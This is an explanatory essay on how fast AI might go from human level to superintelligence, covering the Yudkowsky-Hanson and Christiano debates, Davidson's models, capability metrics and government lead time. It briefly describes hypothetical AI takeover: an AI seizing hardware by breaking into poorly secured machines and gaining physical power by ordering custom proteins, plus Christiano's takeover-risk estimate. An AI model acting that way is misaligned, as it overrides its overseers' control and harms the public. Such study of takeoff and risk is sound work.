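# How fast could AI reach superintelligence, and could governments adapt in time?

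## What takeoff speed means and how it is measured

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) already use their own systems to help build the next ones. If those systems go from writing code to doing the research itself, AI could improve faster than it has under human researchers alone. It might then advance from roughly human-level ability to *superintelligence*, meaning AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every intellectual field. This transition is called the *takeoff*, and takeoff speed is measured by how long it takes. Estimates range from days to decades. Takeoff speed is separate from the starting date, so someone who expects human-level AI next year could still expect superintelligence to take another twenty years.

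The length of a takeoff matters because it affects what people could do in the meantime. A gradual takeoff would leave time to test systems slightly below human level and to win governments' support, according to the Astral Codex Ten essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. In a sudden takeoff, the safeguards would have to be ready before anyone could try them out.

### How AI can improve AI

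Work on a new AI model follows a cycle. A researcher thinks of a change, such as a different way to choose the training data, then writes the code, trains small models with and without the change, and compares them. This takes *experiment compute*, computing power used to test research ideas rather than to train the final model or serve customers. Engineers then use the ideas that work to train a full-size model, which requires keeping a very large number of chips running and repairing whatever breaks.

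AI can take over these steps one at a time, and *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 report by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, gives examples of each. For experiments, Anthropic gives every new model some code that trains a small AI model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same correctness checks. Claude rewrites the code, runs it, times it and repeats. For training, Claude investigated a routine upgrade that had begun crashing tens of thousands of jobs. It traced the fault to a single obscure debugging setting in about two hours, when a person would normally have needed two to three days. The evidence is thinner for ideas. Claude agents worked through an open problem in AI safety, proposing the hypotheses and designing every experiment, but people had picked the problem and written the scoring rubric. As of the report, humans were still better at deciding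 which questions deserve an experiment.

A finished model then helps build its successor, and does this work somewhat better than the previous model did. This process, in which AI does part or all of the work of building better AI, is called *recursive self-improvement*. The *generation time* is the time from one AI system to the successor it helped build.

The feedback can be very weak at the start. *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), illustrates this with Google. If Google makes its search engine 10 percent faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5 percent of their working hours searching, the company saves 0.05 percent of its working time, so its next improvement arrives only very slightly sooner. A better product noticeably speeds up work on the next one only when the product does much of the company's own work.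 Bostrom uses "crossover" for the point at which a system's further improvement comes mainly from its own actions.

Writers disagree about what counts as "recursive self-improvement". Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor entirely by itself. The philosopher Toby Ord uses it much more broadly in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), including cases where humans still do almost all of the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle out. The broader definition has the advantage of leaving open where the process leads. By that definition, recursive self-improvement has plainly begun.

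### Capability, the economy and government

It helps to distinguish how fast AI capability rises from how fast work and output change and how fast governments respond. A faster cycle inside a laboratory does not necessarily mean that the world outside is changing faster.

Suppose a company finishes an AI system tomorrow that drives trucks more safely than any person. AI capability would rise immediately, but freight prices and truckers' jobs would change only as firms bought the vehicles and reorganized their depots, which would take years. This spread of a technology from its first working version into general use is called *diffusion*. Governments would have to decide whether to allow the trucks on public roads, and later what to do for the drivers.

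Different AI abilities can also improve at different speeds. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) distinguish the narrow abilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that raise economic output. AI might start improving much faster at tasks where a computer can check the answer, such as making code run faster, while its usefulness in most jobs improves at the old pace. Conversely, Anthropic expects major changes even if model capabilities froze at their mid-2026 level, because most organizations have barely begun to use existing AI.

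The relevant measure for governments is *government lead time*, the time from the first signs of a problem to help reaching people. It includes noticing the problem, legislating, setting up the administration and making payments. Smarter machines might shorten some of this, but Anthropic points out that they cannot bring forward an election date set by a constitution.

A *universal basic income*, often proposed in debates about AI takeoff, is a regular cash payment to every adult or resident, with no means test or work requirement. Because everyone receives it, the government does not need to identify who lost work to AI. The policy is relevant to takeoff because most households live on wages. Anthropic raises the possibility that human labor could stop being competitive, without claiming to know what such an economy would look like. If that happened, output could rise while many people lost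 their main claim to a share of it. A basic income would be one way to restore that claim, provided that a government could set it up before the wages were gone.

### What counts as fast

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by duration. A fast takeoff lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries. These categories leave out takeoffs that last weeks. Cotton-Barratt and Ord instead count anything from days to months as fast, and years or decades as slow. They also allow a takeoff to end either when AI far exceeds human capacities in almost all areas or when it does almost all economically productive work. The first is a capability milestone and the second an economic one, and they could be years apart.

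In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a test based only on economic output. A takeoff is slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes first. Christiano expected a slow takeoff, though *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano* reports that he gave a fast one about a one-in-three chance.

The term "slow takeoff" is misleading. World output now grows roughly 3 percent a year, doubling about every 25 years. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, which no large economy has sustained, and in Christiano's test that doubling is complete before output first doubles in a single year.

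A blog post titled *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives the arithmetic for a simple case. Let AI be a perfect substitute for human work, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and let AI output triple every year. Holding human output fixed at 1, the years around the first one-year doubling look like this:

| Year | AI output | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.01 | 1.01 |
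| −3 | 0.04 | 1.04 |
| −2 | 0.11 | 1.11 |
| −1 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| +1 | 3.00 | 4.00 |

Total output doubles between year 0 and year 1. Over the previous four years it rises from 1.01 to 2.00, just short of doubling, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the difference. The takeoff therefore counts as slow. Yet AI goes from about 1 percent of world output to three quarters of it in five years, and a government that started paying attention when AI reached a tenth of output would have had three of those years left. If AI output grew tenfold a year instead, the first one-year doubling would begin when it was only an eighth of human output. No four-year doubling would have come first, so the takeoff would count as fast.

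Christiano's test has the advantage of using output, which statisticians already measure, and it doesn't require agreement on what "human-level" means. But it can indicate a fast takeoff even when the technology has developed gradually. If regulation or slow diffusion kept AI out of the economy for a while, output would barely grow as capability climbed, then jump once AI was adopted. *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds* includes this among the uses of output figures that people should drop, or at least qualify with warnings.

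The labels therefore conflict. A three-year transition from human-level AI to superintelligence is moderate for Bostrom, slow for Cotton-Barratt and Ord, and could be either fast or slow by Christiano's test. Writers can avoid most of the confusion by stating how many weeks or years they expect and what they expect to happen in that time.

### Steady and accelerating growth

Two people can agree on how fast AI is improving today but expect very different takeoffs, because they disagree about how long the next few doublings will take. If a quantity doubles in the coming year and keeps doubling every year, ten doublings, about a thousandfold gain, take ten years. If each doubling instead takes half as long as the one before, the first three take a year and nine months, and the tenth takes about 17 hours. However many doublings there are, the total stays below two years.

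Taken literally, the halving sequence means the quantity reaches infinity after two years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field believes this would happen to a real system. Some limit would stop it first, and Ord suggests the generation time, which would have to shrink toward zero for the sequence to continue. Acceleration can also be milder. If successive doublings take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, the total time grows without limit, so progress speeds up forever but never reaches infinity on any particular date.

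AI progress can also speed up because companies keep hiring researchers and buying chips. *Self-sustaining acceleration* excludes this case and means progress that keeps speeding up even if the numbers of human researchers and chips stay fixed. It may not last. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help with some parts of model training more than others, so progress could speed up and then stall when the parts that AI helps less become bottlenecks. An *intelligence explosion* is self-sustaining acceleration that lasts long enough to carry AI far past human level. Some economists, including Cunningham and colleagues, reserve that term for the mathematical case in which capability goes to infinity in finite time. An economist who rejects an intelligence explosion in that strict sense may still think that AI will far surpass human experts.

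### Measuring progress

One quantity whose doubling could be tracked is *algorithmic efficiency*, which rises as better methods reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about two and a half times a year.

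Better methods and more chips both produce better models, so researchers often combine them into one measure, *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If a laboratory trains its new model with four times as much compute as the last one, using methods that need only a third as much for the same result, its effective compute has risen twelvefold.

Economists measure how strongly one quantity drives another with an *elasticity*, the percentage change in the second quantity caused by a 1 percent change in the first. If 1 percent more experiment compute produced 0.4 percent more algorithmic progress, the elasticity would be 0.4. The most disputed elasticity is the *returns to research*, the percentage growth in algorithmic efficiency when total research effort grows by 1 percent. Elasticities are convenient for studying feedback because they can be multiplied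 along a chain of effects. If 1 percent more efficiency gave 0.5 percent more capability, and 1 percent more capability gave 0.6 percent more research effort, then 1 percent more efficiency would add 0.3 percent to research effort. The strength of such feedback determines whether progress becomes self-sustaining or fades.

Efficiency and compute are only inputs, and people want to know how capable the models are. Single benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, stop being informative once the best models score near 100 percent. The research group Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into one capability score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. The statistical method comes from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI uses the results of many models on many benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty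 together, so a model earns more for doing well on hard tests. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed it by setting Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, at its medium setting, at 150, as *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explains.

The index ranks models well enough, but it measures the gaps between them poorly. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where a step from 115 to 130 is not really the same amount of extra intelligence as a step from 85 to 100. The modelling assumptions fix the size of the steps. This is a problem for the takeoff debate because acceleration depends on the shape of the curve, and stretching the scale changes that shape. A model that scores 160 is not twice as capable as one that scores 80 in any useful sense. Doubling effective compute has a definite meaning, although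 how much ability it adds is another question.

### A short history

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the statistician Good (1965) imagined a machine that could far surpass all the intellectual activities of any human. Because designing machines is one of those activities, Good reasoned, such a machine could design even better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion.'" The first of these machines would be "the last invention that man need ever make." Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build it before the end of the twentieth century, but no one did. Cunningham and colleagues note that "unquestionably" was too strong, because better designers need not produce an explosion if each new idea is harder to find than the last or if some other input runs short.

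Computer scientists and futurists, including Ray Solomonoff in 1985 and Hans Moravec in 1999, wrote equations for versions of the process, but these had little influence on later work. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on the dangers of advanced AI, popularized the term "recursive self-improvement" in the 2000s. In 2008 he and the economist Robin Hanson debated takeoff speed at length on a blog. Yudkowsky expected the transition to take between a few hours and a few years, while Hanson expected something more like the Industrial Revolution, with many inventors and decades of change. Their exchange later came out as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), whose title uses "foom" as slang for a very sudden takeoff. Bostrom's book brought the question to a wider public in 2014, and Christiano took over the case for gradual change in 2018.

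Economists joined the debate in 2017, when Philippe Aghion and colleagues worked out the conditions under which AI automation could make economic growth accelerate or even explode. In 2023 the researcher Tom Davidson published an early formal model of takeoff based on computing power. These models shifted the debate from competing analogies to the values of particular quantities, most of which nobody had yet measured.

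The laboratories have since begun to write about recursive self-improvement. OpenAI described it as potentially dangerous in December 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), and Anthropic's report followed in June 2026. In November 2026, METR, an independent evaluation group, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimated that the company's development was about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

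## The case for a takeoff of days or weeks

Writers who take the shortest takeoffs seriously rarely commit to a single number, and the three cited here treat days or weeks as the short end of a range rather than a firm forecast. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, allowed that getting from sustained self-improvement to superintelligence might take "months or years, or days or seconds." Bostrom considered a fast or moderate takeoff likely but did not exclude a slow one, according to *Superintelligence 6*. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, guessed in 2025 that such AI would go from seeming irrelevant to being superintelligent in at most two years, and possibly in almost no time. His guess covers more than the takeoff itself, because it includes the period when the AI still looks irrelevant.

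The three weight the steps differently, but the strongest version of the argument combines them:

1. Human intelligence is far below the limit of what is possible, and minds do not suddenly become harder to improve at the human level.
2. Today's AI lacks at least one important idea, which would make a system far more capable in nearly every field at once.
3. When someone finds that idea, the world will already have much more computing power than the new system needs.
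4. AI is software, so it can copy itself and rewrite its own methods without waiting for new factories.
5. Each improvement helps to produce the next, strongly enough that the gains build on each other instead of dying out.

AI could go from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence in days or weeks, probably inside one project, before anyone outside had time to react.

A takeoff of days or weeks could happen even if some of these premises are false. In his 2008 debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky gave many separate reasons why progress might turn sharply upward and said they need not all be true. Byrnes relies almost entirely on the missing idea, and expects a very short takeoff even if AI contributes little to AI research along the way.

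### Effort, difficulty and chain reactions

Bostrom models the rate at which a system's intelligence rises as *optimization power* divided by *recalcitrance*. Optimization power is the effort that goes into improving the system, whoever supplies it, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve.

If human engineers supply constant effort and the difficulty of improving the AI stays the same, its intelligence rises linearly. Once the AI does most of the work, effort grows along with intelligence, so growth becomes exponential if the difficulty stays constant. If the difficulty also falls, each doubling takes less time than the one before. But if the difficulty rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels the AI's growing contribution and growth is linear again. Bostrom expected effort to rise and difficulty to fall.

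Readers in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion pointed out that the formula has no unit for intelligence, and that Bostrom did not estimate the size of the effort or the point at which AI would supply most of it. The guide also checked the assumption that more attention and money would speed up progress even before that point. Public funding for renewable energy rose steeply around 1980, but measures of progress in the technology showed little response. This is weak evidence because it covers only one technology, but it suggests that more effort does not necessarily speed up progress.

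Yudkowsky explains the feedback with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits an atom, the atom releases more neutrons, and *k* is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. If *k* is below 1, the reaction dies out. Fermi's team raised *k* to 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons emerge late, from the decay of fission products. If *k* had been 1.0006 from the immediate neutrons alone, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

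For an AI, a *k* below 1 means that self-improvement dies out. If *k* is slightly above 1, growth resembles that of the world economy, perhaps at a faster rate. Yudkowsky expects a *k* well above 1, together with quick reinvestment, because an AI can rewrite its code or rent more machines in far less time than it takes to build a chip factory. Small gains can add up to more than a large one if they are reinvested quickly. An investment that grows by a factor of 1.001 every hour grows about 6,300-fold in a year, far more than one that pays back a hundredfold at the end of the year.

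The speed of takeoff depends heavily on how long each round lasts. By the same arithmetic, doubling takes 693 rounds at a *k* of 1.001, which is 29 days if a round lasts an hour but 58 years if it lasts a month. This is why Ord's result on generation time, discussed under computing power and training time, matters so much to this debate.

Christiano has argued that AI will be mediocre at improving itself before it is great at it, which would give people some warning. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), Yudkowsky replied that a reactor with a multiplication factor of 0.999 behaves nothing like one at 1.001, so the mediocre stage might last only a month, or even an hour. He is right about the threshold, but the analogy doesn't establish how fast AI would improve just past it. If each round of self-improvement took a month and multiplied capability by 1.001, capability would take decades to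 double.

Yudkowsky's *Hard Takeoff* (2008) also argues from probability that once AI improves AI, progress should either level off or accelerate sharply, because a gradual takeoff would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A commenter objected that the simplest equation for such growth works at any rate, with no line between fast and slow, so someone has to estimate the rate. Yudkowsky replied that the speeds humans find comfortable are a narrow band among all possible speeds. This is a good reason not to assume a pace comfortable for humans, but without an estimate of the rate it does not favor weeks over decades.

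### From chimpanzee to human

The main evidence that intelligence does not get much harder to improve near the human level comes from evolution. Humans and chimpanzees share about 95 percent of their DNA, and their ancestors separated only a few million years ago. The human brain is about four times as large, with much the same overall anatomy. Yudkowsky reasons from this in several steps:

- Natural selection got from an ape's intelligence to a human's without a hundredfold larger brain, and the later stages do not seem to have taken much longer than the earlier ones.
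- If each gain had been far harder than the last, other species should have had time to nearly catch up, but none has.
- Natural selection works by blind mutation, without foresight. Engineers who understand what they are changing should manage at least as well.
- An AI that improves its own design would also get better at improving it, whereas natural selection worked in much the same way throughout.

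Yudkowsky concedes that the fossil record is hard to quantify. The evidence for a sudden threshold rather than steady returns is even weaker. *Hard Takeoff* says the comparison with chimpanzees only lightly suggests a threshold, because many adaptations could accumulate in a few million years. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), Yudkowsky guesses at such a sequence, in which modelling other apes' minds led to better self-modelling, then to language and politics, and so to stronger selection for outwitting rivals.

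Christiano replies that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection never favored skill at it. The ability to build rockets was a side effect, and side effects can change abruptly, whereas a trait under selection tends to change gradually. AI companies, by contrast, select for usefulness directly. If general intelligence is useful, they will adopt a crude version as soon as it beats the alternatives, and then improve it.

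Yudkowsky replied to Christiano that the reason for the jump from chimpanzee to human abilities matters less than the fact that it happened. He argued that a fairly small addition to a chimpanzee's brain opened up a huge range of fields at once, so such designs are possible and AI developers could find one. He also doubted that a technology with most of the right ideas normally has a proportionate share of the impact. For example, nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with 95 percent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

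The evolutionary argument shows that such a jump is possible, but Christiano's reply shows why developers might still build many useful systems before they reach it. The record since 2021 supports his reply for language models, the text-trained systems behind products such as Claude. In the same exchange, he predicted poor coding assistants, then slightly less poor ones, which would speed up programming considerably, long before superintelligence. He thought the best assistant at the time was not yet useful. Five years later, Claude was tracing faults in Anthropic's training systems in a couple of hours. Progress was rapid, but developers released a long series of partly useful products along the way.

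### One missing idea

Byrnes gives the most detailed recent account of how a jump could happen anyway. Byrnes attributes much of human intelligence to the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and regards it as more or less one learning algorithm repeated across about 100 million similar units. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in a fairly small genome, yet people with that same brain design invented farming, computers and rockets, which their ancestors had not needed on the savannah. Byrnes concludes that intelligence has a fairly simple core that nobody has discovered. Byrnes thinks language models lack this core and make up for it with enormous amounts of computing power and engineering.

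The final stretch would be short because of how such an AI would learn. A language model learns mainly by imitating human text, so it becomes useful early but is then harder to push beyond what people already know. A brain-like AI would have to work things out for itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself. The brain-like AI would seem unimpressive for most of its development, and anything that got it to human-level understanding would probably carry it further. Byrnes expects that once it could do impressive things that language models cannot, only 0 to 30 person-years of research would remain before superintelligence. AI 2027 also forecasts a sharp takeoff, but from language models, and Byrnes reckons that its corresponding figure is in the millions.

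The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt disagreed with Byrnes on several of these points. Researchers needed years to get from the core of a modern language model, which a short guide could explain, to today's systems. Board games do not clearly support a leap either. Go programs as a group took years to pass through the human range, although one version of DeepMind's program went from roughly the level of the thousandth-best human to beyond the best in about 25 hours of a single training run. Greenblatt estimates that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much compute. Developers could also combine an early version of the new algorithm with language models, which would make progress more gradual.

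Another critic argued that evolution must have built the brain from parts that were useful on their own, so partial copies should be useful too. Byrnes replied that language models might already be better at everything a partial copy could do. Similarly, someone who copies a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place, even though engineers developed it from cruder engines that all ran.

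The central disagreement is over what an incomplete version of the algorithm can do. Nobody has built the algorithm, so no experiment has tested this directly. The history of language models is evidence about one kind of AI, and Byrnes's argument is that the next kind will be different.

### Hardware waiting for a better algorithm

A *hardware overhang* is existing computing power that AI cannot use well until someone finds a better algorithm. Suppose a new method needs a thousandth as much compute as the old one to match a human researcher. A company whose chips could run a thousand AI researchers under the old method could then run a million as soon as it installed the new software.

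*Hard Takeoff* argues that while hominid brains grew about fivefold in five million years, a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting machines or breaking into poorly secured ones. Even if 10,000 times the hardware made the AI only ten times faster at improving itself, that could be enough to turn slow self-improvement into a runaway process. Chips also perform sequential steps far faster than neurons, which fire perhaps 100 times a second. Processors in 2008 already ran at two billion cycles a second.

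The potential size of the overhang depends on how efficient intelligence can get. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so high efficiency is possible. Over 25 years, a brain uses about 4.4 megawatt-hours, which a thousand data-center chips drawing 700 watts each would use in a little over six hours. Byrnes thinks a single gaming graphics card could eventually run an AI at human level and human speed, and perhaps train it too. If so, existing chips could support hundreds of millions of such AIs.

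The brain's 20 watts doesn't include the energy evolution used to find its design, though. Yudkowsky cites a rough estimate that natural selection went through between 10^30 and 10^40 organisms before it produced humans. Human engineers should search far more cleverly. Still, the brain's low power use is evidence of how efficient algorithms could become, not of how quickly anyone will find them.

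The main objection to the overhang is that developers would use it up as AI improved. Commenters in the *Superintelligence 6* discussion asked why an AI that could read at superhuman speed would not already have read most of the internet before it reached human level. Likewise, if more hardware helped and was cheap, its developers would already have bought it. Greenblatt argues that more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, someone will probably run a much less efficient version of the same method on a huge cluster and use it to automate large parts of AI research. People would then learn of the method while it was still expensive.

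Supporters can answer that the right method might not work at all until someone finds a missing idea, so there would be no weak version worth scaling up before then. Byrnes expects the early work to look like toy research that attracts little money. But then the missing idea would cause the sudden jump, and the spare hardware would only make it larger. The hardware overhang is therefore not an independent reason to expect a short takeoff, unless a small group makes the discovery and only afterwards gets access to large machines.

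### Intelligence that can be copied

Yudkowsky argues that an AI could outdo humanity at research without the computing power of the whole species, partly because a trained AI can be copied in the time it takes to transfer a file, while a scientist takes about two decades to raise and educate. By a naive count, humanity's seven billion brains perform about 10^26 operations per second, but few people are scientists, fewer still work on the relevant problem, and those who do must sleep, attend meetings and explain their ideas to each other in words. Yudkowsky suspects that a moderately well-funded project could buy as much computing power as humanity effectively applies to such a problem.

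Thinking faster does not remove every delay. *Superintelligence 6* cites the writer Kevin Kelly, who argues that a faster thinker would soon have to wait for slower processes. Yudkowsky replies that a capable agent looks for ways around obstacles, and would first make the improvements that need only code. Byrnes's scenario still includes at least one delay, because training the new AI from scratch to adult level might take a couple of weeks. A single training run could then take it from unimpressive to superintelligent, perhaps within the same week.

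In the 2013 scenario, a fast-thinking AI gains power over the physical world by working out how proteins fold, ordering custom proteins from laboratories by email, and using them to build molecular machines. Progress since then provides a partial test. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 greatly improved predictions of protein structure in 2020, but the rest of the scenario did not follow. AlphaFold 2 was a specialized system that could not redesign itself or plan anything. In the 2021 exchange, Yudkowsky accepted protein folding as something AI could do before a takeoff, and counted AlphaFold 2's sudden lead over rival methods as evidence for abrupt progress. The progress was abrupt within its field, but it also showed that a narrow system could do a task that once seemed to mark the approach of superintelligence.

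### Hanson's case for many small improvements

Hanson doubted that one project could get far ahead of everyone else. In 2008 he asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over most industries. Hanson suggested that Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and videoconferencing in 1968, was the real person who came closest. Engelbart understood early that computers could help people build better computer tools. Yet his team did not become radically productive, lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that useful tools require thousands of small insights, which accumulate across a large community of builders and users.

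Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's tools never improved the brains of the people using them, while an AI could improve the system that does its thinking. Improvements also might not spread through the community, because a change that helps one AI might be useless to another with a different design. Yudkowsky compared this to hominids, which pulled far ahead of chimpanzees because their genetic improvements could not spread to chimpanzees. Poorer countries, by contrast, can catch up with richer ones by importing technology. If self-improvement accelerates, a lead of seven days might be enough to shut down every competitor.

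Events have favored Hanson's view on sharing. Today's leading language models mostly use variations of one design, the transformer, and ideas move between companies through papers and departing staff. Yudkowsky partly conceded the point in 2013, noting that open-source chess programs had improved faster because their developers shared algorithms. But sharing mainly affects who leads, and a community of AIs could still improve very quickly together. People still would not keep up, as Yudkowsky argued in the debate, because nobody can install a better algorithm in a human brain.

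Hanson's point about small insights is more relevant to speed. If progress needs thousands of them and each requires an experiment, the AI has to do thousands of experiments, however fast it thinks. Yudkowsky and Byrnes's argument for a fast takeoff works only if most of those insights are unnecessary or follow quickly from one central idea.

### What applies to language models

Two of the premises depend on a new kind of AI. These are that a single idea is missing and that finding it would make a very large stock of hardware available. Companies already fill their data centers with language models, and a modest gain in efficiency would not suddenly give them a thousand times as many AI researchers. The other premises also apply to language models. Nothing suggests that human ability is the limit for them, and companies can copy them and have them edit training code. They also help build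 their successors, but whether they help enough for the gains to sustain themselves has to be measured.

A takeoff of weeks from language models alone would therefore need feedback strong enough, and rounds short enough, to fit thousands of ordinary improvements into that time. Byrnes doesn't expect this. In terms of Bostrom's fraction, people who predict a sharp takeoff from language models think that AI will stay hard to improve but that the effort to improve it will grow even faster. Byrnes thinks that improvement will become easy after a change of method, and in 2025 guessed that the change was 5 to 25 years away. Byrnes estimates that more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance instead see language models as on a smooth path to superintelligence.

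Byrnes also predicted that language models would remain research aids, like search engines or programming tools, rather than become autonomous researchers. That looks doubtful as of late 2026. Claude agents have already proposed hypotheses and designed experiments for an open problem in AI safety, though people chose the problem. If such agents keep improving, they could also help find a better learning algorithm, perhaps sooner than Byrnes expected. Byrnes has said this would change little, since the danger begins once the new algorithm exists.

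In such a takeoff, AI capability would rise while the economy and government had barely started to respond. Yudkowsky told Christiano in 2021 that world output would probably stay on its usual trend until the very end, partly because regulation and slow adoption would limit the economic effect of earlier AI. Byrnes also expects superintelligence to arrive before its developers have widely deployed its immediate predecessors. Governments would then get no warning from economic statistics and would have to rely on whatever they had set up beforehand.

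## The case for a takeoff of months to a few years

A takeoff could last only a year or two without requiring a conceptual breakthrough. Language models have improved through many ordinary steps, and many forecasters expect such steps to lead to superintelligence. They expect progress to be several times faster once AI does the research, so that one year brings several years' worth of advances.

### Christiano's argument for gradual change

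Christiano (2018) argued in *Takeoff speeds* that a slightly worse version of a technology is easier to build, so someone will build AI that falls a little short of superintelligence first. He expected this weaker AI to transform the world already, bringing economic growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great as superintelligence would. Yudkowsky, by contrast, expected the world to look fairly normal until shortly before superintelligence.

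In November 2026, Christiano gave a much more urgent forecast in Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026). He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers do not slow down. He thought the risk of an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, was closer to 10 percent than 1 percent in that year, and significantly higher if companies pressed ahead without precautions. Christiano sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation but said he was speaking as a private citizen. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that two things helped change Christiano's view: hundreds of mathematical results from OpenAI and Anthropic systems in about a month, and METR's assessment of Anthropic.

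Christiano still expects a continuous process. His main short-term worry is that companies are automating AI development itself, which rapidly increases both the amount and the quality of research labor, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*. But if superintelligence did arrive within a year, it would probably count as a fast takeoff by his 2018 test, because world output is growing far too slowly to complete a four-year doubling by then. It would count as slow only if output took several more years to respond. In that one-in-three case, governments would not get the long period of visible economic change that the 2018 argument seemed to imply.

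### Davidson's 2023 model

Tom Davidson quantified the gradual view in 2023. His model ranks AI systems by the effective compute used to train them. The model depends on how much more effective compute it takes to train an AI that can do all human jobs than one that can do 20 percent of them, weighted by economic value. Davidson's guesses ranged from ten times more to a billion times more, with the most weight near ten thousand.

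Two kinds of feedback help AI cross that gap. Impressive systems attract investment, which pays for more chips, and AI takes over part of the work of improving software and hardware. Another parameter sets how much the remaining human tasks and physical equipment slow progress. Davidson ran the model many times with different values. His central estimate was that AI would go from being able to do 20 percent of jobs to being able to do all of them in about three years, whether or not it had been adopted that widely, and would reach superintelligence within another year.

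Davidson uses a rough calculation to explain why the last stage is so short. If 20,000 researchers take two years to double the efficiency of AI software, the doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. By the time AI can do the research, the next doubling might take a hundred times as much work, or four million researcher-years. But training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so a company that could train such a system could also run about 100 million copies. They would finish in a few weeks if they could all work in parallel without waiting for experiments.

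The model originally put human-level AI around 2040, but compute and algorithms then improved faster than Davidson had expected. With newer data, it gives the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The three-year estimate is harder to check because it depends on a guess at the gap in effective compute and because nobody has a good way to tell when AI can do 20 percent of jobs.

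### Several years of progress in one

Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, simulated what happens after AI takes over all the research at an AI company. The simulation starts by replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast, which multiplies research labor by 900. The company gets no more chips, so all further progress comes from software, which includes algorithms, training data and any other way to get more out of the same hardware. Better software speeds up research as much as adding more AI researchers would, and the faster research improves the software again.

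Davidson and Houlden chose a range for each of four inputs:

- **Initial speed-up.** Software progress becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. The figure is far below 900 because researchers duplicate each other's work and have to share the same chips. Answers from five AI researchers implied a speed-up of 10 or 28 times, depending on how the question was put, and Davidson and Houlden deliberately chose a lower median.
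- **Returns to research.** These range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Above 1, each doubling of software quality takes less time than the one before. Below 1, it takes more.
- **Room for improvement.** Software can become between a million and 10^16 times as efficient before it reaches a limit. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated researchers takes about 10,000 times as many operations as a human brain performs while learning. They add further gains because a brain sees little data, spends much of its time on irrelevant material and has to work within biological constraints. They admit that this involves a fair amount of guesswork.
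- **Parallel work.** At the median, doubling the number of researchers working at once raises the pace by only about 23 percent.

A year of progress here means what software and additional compute together have recently achieved in a year, roughly a tenfold increase in effective compute. Software accounts for about half of that progress, so three years of progress from software alone would require about six years' worth of software improvement.

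In 57 percent of the simulations, at least three years of progress fit into one year, and in 41 percent they fit into four months. At least ten years of progress fit into one year in 18 percent of simulations and into four months in 12 percent. Davidson and Houlden think thirty years of progress could not fit into one year without a major change in how AI works.

The one-year results depend mostly on the initial speed-up. Three years of progress in one year requires software to improve six times as fast as before, on average, and ten years of progress requires twenty times. In the range Davidson and Houlden chose, the initial speed-up has about a 60 percent chance of exceeding six and a 17 percent chance of exceeding twenty. Those odds nearly match the simulation's results, so a company could get three years of progress in one without any self-sustaining acceleration. At the median values,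 each doubling at first takes only about 3 percent less time than the last, and progress begins to slow about a sixth of the way to the limit.

The shortest bursts depend much more on feedback. Fitting ten years of progress into four months requires software to improve sixty times as fast as before, well beyond the largest initial speed-up. The 12 percent of simulations that reach this pace do so because progress keeps accelerating.

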